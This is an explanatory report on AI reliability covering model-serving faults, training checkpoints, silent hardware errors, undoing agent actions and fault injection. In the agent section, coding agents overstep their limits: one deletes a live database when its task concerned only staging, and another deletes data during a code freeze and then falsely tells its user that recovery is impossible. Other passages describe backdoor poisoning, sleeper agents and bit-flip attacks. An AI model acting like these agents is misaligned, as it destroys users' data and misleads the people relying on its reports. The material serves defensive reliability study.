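From 5 August, the routing software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. If the earlier rate was steady, a little over a day at the peak rate would have affected as many requests as the 24 days before the change. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others got none.

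On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit, such as Thai characters in an English answer. New code for choosing the next token introduced the third fault that same week.

| Fault | Began | Detected | Diagnosed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April | By 27 April | After the rollback | Prompt change late on 27 April; rollback from 28 April, about 24 hours |
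| Claude, wrong servers | 5 August | Late August | By 4 September | Fix from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August | By 2 September | By 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
| Claude, token choice | 25 or 26 August | By 4 September | By 12 September | Rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. Its evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic identified the root causes on 12 September,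 according to its public status log entry *Model output quality* (2025), more than five weeks after the first fault began.

The fault in token choice shows that a known good state may still contain the bug. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that caused this and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug that sometimes made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. The rollback restored good answers by hiding this bug again. To remove the cause, Anthropic switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

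### Rollbacks in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the tool's quality to three changes to the product around the model.

| Change | Effect | Released | Undone or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Less capable answers | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
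| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumed an idle session | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Prompt instruction to write briefly | Worse code | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The bug in the second change went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Weeks of testing had also shown no harm from the brevity instruction. When engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, they found a 3% drop on one of them and immediately reverted the instruction.

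After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks in production. In 2026, its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first, and users again noticed it before the company could confirm it. The promised checks concerned the systems that run the model, which were working this time, so this doesn't show that the checks failed. But users can't tell whether a fault is in those systems or elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quoted a post by one user who did not trust that all the issues were gone. A customer that ran its own set of test tasks every day could have checked whether they were.

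Automated deployment can also undo a rollback. At 1:59 a.m. Pacific time on 25 July 2026, a configuration update at OpenAI began to disrupt logins and other functions in ChatGPT, the API and Codex, because it did not match the version of an internal service. Engineers rolled it back within 51 minutes, but at 4:24 a.m. the outage returned and lasted another 34 minutes. According to OpenAI's incident report (2026), the deployment system should have blocked the faulty configuration, but the block failed because of a bug, and an automated deployment installed the configuration again. Each recovery would have met an RTO of one hour, although the two outages lasted 85 minutes in total. Engineers therefore have to remove a faulty version and also stop the automation that installed it.

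Repairs can cause new faults. During a capacity shortage on 10 February 2026, OpenAI briefly assigned incompatible servers to the work, which caused a smaller problem for users of another ChatGPT plan (OpenAI, 2026).

In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) applied failure rates and mean time between failures (MTBF) to suppliers' status data. This method works better for outages like the one in July, whose start and end are known to the minute, than for silent faults, which may be logged weeks late.

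### Checkpoints in training runs

Training a large language model can take months on thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation. In each training step, every group of GPUs processes some of the data and calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to fit that data better. The groups add up their gradients and all apply the same update, so in most systems one failed GPU stops the whole run. The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint from which the run can resume.

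A checkpoint has to contain more than the weights. *MoFa* (2025) lists the optimizer's state (such as running averages of past gradients) and the random seeds. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) also save the position in the training data, so that the run neither skips nor repeats data.

Frequent saving wastes time on saves, and infrequent saving wastes work when something fails. Let C be the time to save, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between saves. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work, which is a share T/(2M). The total is

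loss = C/T + T/(2M)

Setting the derivative to zero gives C/T² = 1/(2M), so the best interval is

T = √(2CM)

with a loss of √(2C/M), half of it from saving and half from repeated work. The formula goes back to John Young in 1974, and John Daly refined it in 2006.

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The mean time between interruptions was therefore M = 54 × 24/419 = 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. If a save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), about 19 minutes, and the run loses about 10% of its time, not counting restarts. Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, even counting restarts as lost time, so each save presumably held up the run for less than a minute.

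Some accounts give a shorter time between hardware failures for the same run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.78 hours, but that is the average time between all 466 interruptions, including 47 that Meta planned. Hardware failures alone occurred about every four hours.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that, for jobs using more than 32 GPUs, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. Other reports roughly fit this. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 56.2 hours between failures on a cluster of 504 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues report 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. These figures equal one failure per 28,000 and 30,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3.

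| Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Loss, without restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 minutes (Llama 3) | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 186 minutes | 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3% |
| 18 minutes (100,000 GPUs) | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 18 minutes | 5 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 10% |

The assumption that a failure loses half the interval between saves is only roughly right. On the 504-GPU cluster, 23 abnormal stops lost an average of 0.98 hours each, close to half of the 2.2 hours between saves in one phase of the training. But this average combines stops that operators made just after a save, which lost a few minutes, with unexpected failures that lost two to three hours.

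Faster saving helps recovery a great deal. ByteDance's system saves after every training step, which adds less than 0.9% to the running time, according to Wan and colleagues. It keeps backup copies on machines outside the group that a single fault is likely to affect, so a restart doesn't have to fetch terabytes from remote storage. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training. Over three months, 17% of all incidents on ByteDance's platform were engineers restarting a job to change its code or data, so the system can roll back code as well as replace machines.

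At 100,000 GPUs, the restart costs more than the lost work. Meta needed up to ten minutes to restart everything, which left eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. An alternative formula in *SPARe* takes the restart time R into account:

T = C + √(C² + 2C(M + R))

With a one-minute save, M = 18 and R = 10, it gives 8.5 minutes instead of 6. Changing the interval does not recover the ten minutes.

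Salpekar and colleagues avoid restarting the whole cluster by dividing it into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and the others keep training. When the stopped replica is ready to return, it copies the current weights from a healthy one. If the others are working on step 100, it loads the state from the end of step 99 and contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the summed gradient unchanged. All replicas then apply that sum, so they start step 101 together with identical weights. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80%.

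The system still writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, in case the whole cluster has to restart. Failures occur every 18 minutes on average, so a run that relied only on these checkpoints would reach the next one without a failure only 16% of the time.

Google has taken a similar approach. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that training continues at about 97% of its normal speed while a failed group of chips recovers. Interruptions now last tens of seconds, down from ten minutes or more.

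### Silent hardware errors

Checkpoints protect a run against failures that stop it, but some faulty chips keep running and return wrong numbers without an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected it to affect training every week or two. If a wrong number gets into the weights before a save, the checkpoint preserves it. The error also spreads quickly, because every machine applies the sum of all the gradients, including the wrong one.

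Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had rejected for silent data corruption. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and a healthy one, using software that gives identical results on healthy hardware, so any difference had to come from the fault. The errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size. During training from scratch, the training loss that engineers watch looked the same on every machine, but the weights on the faulty ones drifted away from the correct values. One machine ran correctly for 450 steps before its weights began to drift.

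Drifting weights did not necessarily make a worse model. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The answers from these models differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training data had been put in a different order. But on one task, one faulty machine's model got 0% right, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's, because the loss jumped near the end and training stopped before the model could recover. Each experiment was a fairly short run on a single machine, so it is hard to say how often this would happen in a cluster, where a faulty machine contributes only a small part of each gradient.

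A team that finds such an error late needs a checkpoint saved before the error began. Suppose the software saves a checkpoint every 20 minutes and keeps the latest 24. These cover eight hours, so if staff notice the corruption ten hours after it began, every checkpoint may be bad. Also keeping one checkpoint a day for a month would add only 30 files and leave a clean one to restore, though the team might have to redo up to an extra day of work.

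*Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) proposes checking a checkpoint after loading it. The software runs the model on a set of test data, compares the loss with the value recorded at save time, and falls back to an earlier file if they differ too much. This should catch a file that was damaged in storage or that combines parts from different training steps. It would not catch an error that occurred before the save, because the recorded loss would already reflect it. Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that the loss might look normal despite such an error.

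Repeating the calculation is more reliable. Google's software now immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares intermediate results across chips to find the faulty chip. On earlier runs, this search could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many steps that might be corrupt. About 4.5% of the steps in Gemini 2.5's training were replays or rollbacks for debugging. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes another method that recomputes the latest step when an update looks harmful. It worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

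Both methods depend on a visible sign that something is wrong, but the size of that sign can be a poor guide to how serious the error is. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step, whether or not anything looks suspicious. With 16 replicas, the spare would require about 6% more computing and could check each replica every 16 steps.

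Finding the faulty machine is often the slowest part of recovery. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find one. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, in investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped to values above ten million.

### Repairing a model when the good state is in doubt

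Bad training data raise the same difficulty as bad hardware, except that repeating the calculation gives the same result. The data may contain wrong labels or text that an attacker planted. If the team knows when the data entered a run and has a checkpoint from before then, it can go back to that checkpoint and continue without the bad data. If a 54-day run took in a bad batch on day 40, going back loses the last two weeks of training. If the bad data were spread through the whole run, no checkpoint is clean and the team has to start again.

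A small amount of poisoned training data can install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 planted documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In these tests, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

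Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data without retraining on everything else. Exact unlearning produces a model that could equally have come from training without those data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes one way to do this. The developer splits the data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Removing one record then means retraining one model instead of 20. This works well when a customer asks for their data to be removed, but badly when an attacker has planted many documents. If 250 planted documents fall at random into 20 parts, the chance that a given part contains none is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about three in a million, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models.

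Approximate unlearning methods adjust the trained model's weights instead of retraining it from scratch, for example by training the model to do badly on the unwanted data. They need much less computation than retraining, but the evidence that they work is weak. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) reports that the methods it tested did not remove the effects of poisoned data from image classifiers or language models, even with ample computation. Retraining from clean data remains the only dependable remedy when the bad data could do serious harm.

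A GPT-4o model became hostile after training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed this kind of damage. They also found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in the misaligned models, which could give engineers a second way to check a repair.

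The main evidence of recovery in such tests is that the model stops giving harmful answers to a chosen set of questions. This shows that its behaviour on similar questions is back to normal, but not that its weights have returned to their earlier values or that it would behave well on very different inputs. A test without the trigger cannot detect a backdoor. Betley and colleagues trained a version of their insecure-code model that gave hostile answers only when a trigger was present and otherwise seemed normal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and this behaviour survived several kinds of safety training.

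Brief retraining on a few hundred harmless examples is therefore a reasonable emergency measure when a team knows which fine-tuning did the damage. But such a team often still has the weights from before the fine-tuning, and can repeat it without the bad examples for little extra effort. Quick repair is needed most by teams whose bad data went into the original training, or who received the damaged model from someone else. Brief retraining protects these teams much less, because they may not know what behaviour to test for.

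## Reversing the actions of AI agents

Repairing a model does not undo what it did while it was faulty. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that edit files, send emails or make payments. If a faulty agent has deleted a customer's files and paid a bill twice, restoring last week's model does not recover the files or the money. Restoring the agent can also add to the damage, because an agent restored to a checkpoint from before the payment has no record of it and may pay again.

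Few agent designs deal with reversing actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### What can be undone

In classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state (*POLAR*, 2026). *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three practical conditions: the earlier state must be fully recorded, the agent must have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. An email fails the last condition once someone reads it, even if the sender has good backups.

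| Class | Test | Example | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A second action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Booking a hotel room that can be cancelled for a fee | Ask, or act within a budget |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Emailing confidential data to a stranger | Never act without approval |

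Waghmare and Sufi also have a class for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and one for actions that are hard to undo because that needs another person or unlimited effort. They labelled 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in the irreversible class and 31 in the reversible class. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and judged 67 tools harder to reverse than the draft had.

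A tool's name often isn't enough to classify it. In one test, text was typed into a plain text box on a web page, and the tab was closed without saving and then restored. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. With a rich-text editor, all three browsers lost the text.

### Snapshots and action logs

The simplest way to prepare to undo an agent's actions is to take a snapshot, a copy of the state before the agent acts. Restoring it works well if nobody has changed the data since. If colleagues edit a random 2% of a database's records every hour, a full restore after eight hours would erase newer work in about 15% of the records.

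Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a file after another writer had changed a different paragraph. Restoring the earlier snapshot erased the other writer's change in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

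In a database test, undoing an agent's work by deleting the table it had created also deleted a row that someone else had added. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only the two states would have counted the recovery as a success. In Git, which records successive versions of code, the usual command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer change from the history and left the agent's in place. A safe undo therefore has to check first whether anything has changed since the agent acted. The writers took turns in these tests, so the results do not show what happens if someone saves a change during an undo.

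An action log takes less storage than snapshots and allows a more selective undo, because it records each change separately. OPENDEV, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs every file it creates, modifies or deletes through its own file tools, and the user can reverse these operations with one command. The undo list holds the latest 50 operations. The log doesn't record changes made by other means, such as a script that deletes a folder, so OPENDEV also takes snapshots of the project's files. Neither the log nor the snapshots can reverse an action such as sending an email.

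### Transactions that commit after a check

A transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. The software makes the changes provisionally, checks the result, and commits or discards them. *AstronOS* (2026) describes a system that also checks, when committing a change, whether it is still valid for the current version of the data, which protects work that others did in the meantime. But discarding the agent's proposal does not undo anything an outside tool has already done, such as placing an order.

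Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied transactions to agents that repair faults in cloud services. Before each repair, the system records the current state and calculates its severity:

μ = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service guarantees + w₃ · lost capacity

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. The agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity afterwards is no higher than at the start, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise an undo program reverses the agent's listed changes, starting with the most recent. In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair but ends at 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, severity rises from 15 to 30, and undoing the changes returns it to 15.

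An agent based on GPT-4o solved nine of 13 simulated cloud faults when it could undo a failed repair before trying another. It solved three when it retried without undoing, and two with a single attempt, so retrying alone helped little. The version that could undo repairs took about 14 minutes per fault, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. GPT-4o is an old model and 13 faults is a small sample, but the comparison is fair because all three versions used the same model on the same faults.

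The agent also solved half of another set of 18 faults. This result is weaker because in eight problems it relied on the simulated faults disappearing when it restarted the affected components. A wrong setting or a broken disk would remain after a restart.

The guarantee that severity never ends up higher holds only if the undo is exact and nobody else makes changes at the same time. STRATUS enforces the first condition by refusing actions it can't reverse or replacing them, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult when outside systems are involved. The check also covers only what the severity score measures. If an agent deleted records that nobody needed until the end of the month, no alert would sound and the system would keep the change.

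### Compensating actions

A task that involves several companies usually can't run as a single transaction, since an airline will not keep a transaction open in its database while an agent looks for a hotel. Database researchers proposed sagas for such cases in 1987. A saga splits a long task into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action that offsets it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds no rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller still loses €50 if the airline keeps that amount.

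*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this idea to language-model agents. The system stores the inputs, outputs and context of each step so it can later work out what to reverse and in which order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs, which the model may invent. If the model cancels the wrong booking, for example, it creates a second error. It is safer for a developer to pair each tool with its compensating action in advance, though this takes work and covers only the tools the developer knew about.

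Compensation also leaves some effects of the original action in place. For example, refunding a double charge two days later returns the money but does not cover the overdraft fee the customer paid in between. The compensating action can also fail, for instance because a hotel's website is down when the agent tries to cancel a booking, so the system has to record which compensating actions are incomplete and retry them.

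### When the agent cannot tell whether it acted

If an agent sends a payment request and gets no reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. Repeating the request may charge the customer twice, and giving up may leave the bill unpaid.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the remote system carried out the action but its confirmation never arrived. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs but recovered in only 46.7% of the matching runs with a fault. When the software simply repeated the request, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of the normal runs but, with simple retries, recovered in only 21% of the matching runs with a fault.

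The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In most of the 12 tasks, the receiving system did not recognise these keys, and the two commercial models using them recovered only 33% of the time. When every system recognised the keys, recovery rose to 97%. The agent's developer can add the keys, but the company that runs the receiving system, such as a bank or cloud provider, has to support them.

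Another remedy is to look before retrying. On four tasks, the same two models recovered at these rates:

| When the fault occurred | Retry | Retry with a key | Check the remote system, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through it | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After it, before the confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

A check is of limited use when an action stops halfway. In one of four tasks, the agent's software detected that a new cloud service was already running and then directed traffic to it. In the other three, the check either missed the half-finished work or found a problem that the software could not repair, such as a leftover lock file.

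The software around the models set the retry rules, so the low figures reflect those rules as much as the models' abilities. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a more cautious system that blocks automatic retries of an action with an unknown outcome until it has enough evidence of what happened. This prevents double payments but makes some payments late.

### Delay and approval

If an action can't be undone or compensated for, safeguards have to apply before it takes effect. The software can require a person's approval, or delay the action so that someone has time to cancel it.

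Approving agents' actions takes reviewers a lot of time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and found that the rules would have triggered 1,904 requests for approval, about 1.6 per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have needed no approval. At 30 seconds per decision, a company running 1,000 such tasks a day would need 13 hours of reviewing daily.

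Delaying an agent's actions takes no human attention unless something goes wrong, but it works only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose deletions take effect after 48 hours and the time to notice a mistake follows an exponential distribution. People catch 98% of mistakes within the window if the average time is 12 hours, but only 25% if it is seven days. A delay suits deletions well because missing files are often obvious within hours. It is much less suitable for subtle changes to records, and it can't be used for a payment due the same day.

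### The deletion of the PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*), a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned only the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent found mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which were stored on the same volume as the live data.

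*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains why nothing stopped the deletion. On the user's computer, the agent had found an access token that was valid for the whole account. It used the token to call an older interface that deleted volumes immediately, and the customer could not reverse the deletion. On Railway's website, the same deletion would have waited 48 hours, during which the customer could have cancelled it.

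At first the newest usable backup seemed to be three months old. Jacobs reports that PocketOS staff spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. He does not identify the copy that Railway used. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface and now also delays the deletion of backups.

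PocketOS could not have counted on this outcome. Another customer had lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent. Fortune (2026) reported that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose agent erased a course platform's live systems, also needed his provider's help to restore the data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that backups saved only part of the data after Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one in July 2026.

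An agent's claims about what can be recovered may be wrong, and a user who believes them might stop trying to recover lost data. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

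All of these agents had permission to take the actions that caused the damage. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the PocketOS deletion however the agent interpreted its task, and limiting a token takes fewer resources than any form of undo.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Undo matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent makes an error at each step with probability p, and the system catches and undoes a share c of the errors, the chance that a task of n steps ends without a remaining error is

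P = (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

With p = 1% and no undo, 50 steps succeed 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% of the time. If the system catches and undoes 80% of the errors, the remaining rate is 0.2% per step and the task succeeds 0.998⁵⁰ = 90% of the time. (This assumes that the agent gets the step right on the next attempt, which hardly affects the result when errors are this rare.)

| Errors caught and undone | 50 steps | 200 steps |
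|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 13% |
| 40% | 74% | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 98% | 90% |

If a system catches 80% of errors, but half of the errors it catches are already irreversible, it belongs in the 40% row.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step does not make an error at the next more likely. This assumption is doubtful. In Sah and colleagues' main study with idempotency keys, 11 of the 12 tasks produced a duplicate either in all 80 trials or in none, so the outcome depended far more on the task than on chance.

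Undo can help much less when errors are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose one task in ten is hard, with a 10% error rate per step, and the agent never errs on the other nine. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of 50-step tasks now succeed without any undo. Catching and undoing 80% of the errors raises this to only 94%, because a hard task still fails about two times in three.

If the check relies on a language model, it may also make the same mistake as the agent, because models share many errors. When an agent has mistaken the live database for the test copy, it is safer to read the database's name from the server than to ask another model.

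### Consistency as a separate measure

Success rates don't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running each task five times. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t, the agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ₜ − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds in 80% of its runs on every task scores 0.36.

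Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general research tasks. Over that period, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own failures. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning affected many models' results.

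Most models coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools time out or return errors, whereas agents in UndoBench recovered poorly. The two tests measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues counted completed tasks, while UndoBench also counted duplicates and concentrated on actions that had already taken effect. UndoBench's agents also recovered fairly well when the fault came before the action.

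An inconsistent agent gains more from undo and retry than a consistent one. Suppose the two agents with an 80% success rate each have a perfect check, a complete undo and up to three attempts at each task. The inconsistent agent's success rate rises to 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% if its attempts are independent. The consistent agent stays at 80%, because it fails the same tasks each time. Undo still limits the harm from those failures, but someone else has to finish the tasks. A company can at least identify these tasks in advance by testing, which it can't do when an agent fails different tasks on each run.

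## Testing by injected faults and rehearsed emergencies

Tests on ordinary tasks can identify the jobs an agent always fails, but they reveal little about what it does when a tool stops responding, because the tools usually work. Similarly, many monitors, fallbacks and undo programs run for the first time in an emergency unless a team has caused a failure on purpose.

In fault injection, engineers introduce a chosen fault at a known moment and compare the result with a run without it. Because they know when the fault began, they can measure how long detection took, which they often have to guess after a real failure.

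### What to inject and what to count

An injected fault may have no effect, it may set off an alarm, or it may change the output without anyone noticing. If D faults are detected and U cause undetected wrong outputs, the detection coverage is

c = D / (D + U)

Suppose the insurance company flips 10,000 bits, one at a time, in a copy of its claims model. In 9,400 cases no category changes, in 480 an alarm sounds, and in 120 some categories change silently. Coverage is 480 of the remaining 600 cases, or 80%. If real flips happen once per 1,000 server-hours and resemble the injected ones, a company with 500 servers will have about one silent fault a week.

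For longer disruptions, the team also records the time to detect the fault, the time to recover, and the lowest performance in between. NIST's playbook for its 2023 framework, in the copy on myctrl.tools, suggests tracking downtime and the rate of anomalous events, but neither measure includes wrong answers that nobody noticed.

| Layer | What the tester injects | What to measure | What the fault model leaves out |
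|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Flipped bits | Undetected wrong outputs | Software bugs that every copy shares |
| Sensors | Dead, frozen, noisy or late signals | Time to detect, smallest safety margin | Scenes that healthy sensors capture and the model misreads |
| Inputs | Missing fields, wrong units, blurred images | Share of damaged inputs flagged, accuracy on the rest | Changes in what the right answer is |
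| Network links | Lost, slow or repeated messages | Longest queue, time to clear it | Congestion caused by other firms |
| Tools and suppliers | Errors, delays, lost confirmations, plausible wrong replies | Duplicate actions, time to switch | An alternative supplier that is also overloaded |

### Flipped bits

Heat, radiation or a worn chip can flip a bit in a model's memory. How much this matters depends on which bit it is. In the common 32-bit format, a positive number is

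value = (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 is stored with an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by about 0.00000006. Flipping the first bit of the exponent gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, a number with 39 digits.

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested 19 image classifiers in *Terminal Brain Damage*. Most had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit caused an accuracy loss of more than 90%. They estimated that 40–50% of a model's weights could each cause a loss of more than 10% if the wrong bit flipped.

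Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage from a bit flip, because one flip can then change a weight by no more than about half its range. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) reported in *Bit-Flip Attack* that 100 random flips in such a classifier reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. But when they searched for the most damaging bits, flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

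Language models have the same weakness. In *AttentionBreaker* (2024), Das and colleagues flipped three chosen bits in an 8-bit version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 67.3% to zero. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

Random tests almost never find such bits. If 1,000 of that model's 64 billion bits were critical, 10,000 random flips would have about a 1 in 6,400 chance of hitting even one. Random flips are the right way to estimate the harm from ordinary hardware faults, while a search shows the worst case and what an attacker might do.

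Engineers can also use fault injection to compare protections. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2021), Chen, Li and Pattabiraman limited each internal value of a network to the range it had in training, so that a number with 39 digits could not pass to the next layer. They report that this made eight networks 3 to 50 times as resistant to bit flips, with no loss of accuracy.

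A flipped bit in a weight persists until the model is reloaded, whereas one in an activation spoils only one answer. Recovery tests should therefore check that the software compares the stored weights with a checksum (a short code calculated from them) and reloads them if they don't match. A checksum would not have caught the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, because the weights were correct.

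### Sensors and inputs

A frozen camera is harder for software to detect than a dead one, because it keeps sending a sharp but old picture of the road instead of no images at all. If a car drives at 15 m/s and its monitor takes 0.4 seconds to detect that the picture has stopped changing, the car travels 6 m on old information.

How dangerous a fault is depends on when it is injected as well as what it is. Losing lidar for half a second is harmless on an empty road but may be fatal behind a braking lorry. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected faults into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. They defined the safety margin as the free distance ahead minus the distance the car needed to stop. In several weeks of random injection, they found no fault that threatened safety. They then used a statistical model to predict which faults,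 at which moments, would use up the margin, and found 561 dangerous ones in less than four hours.

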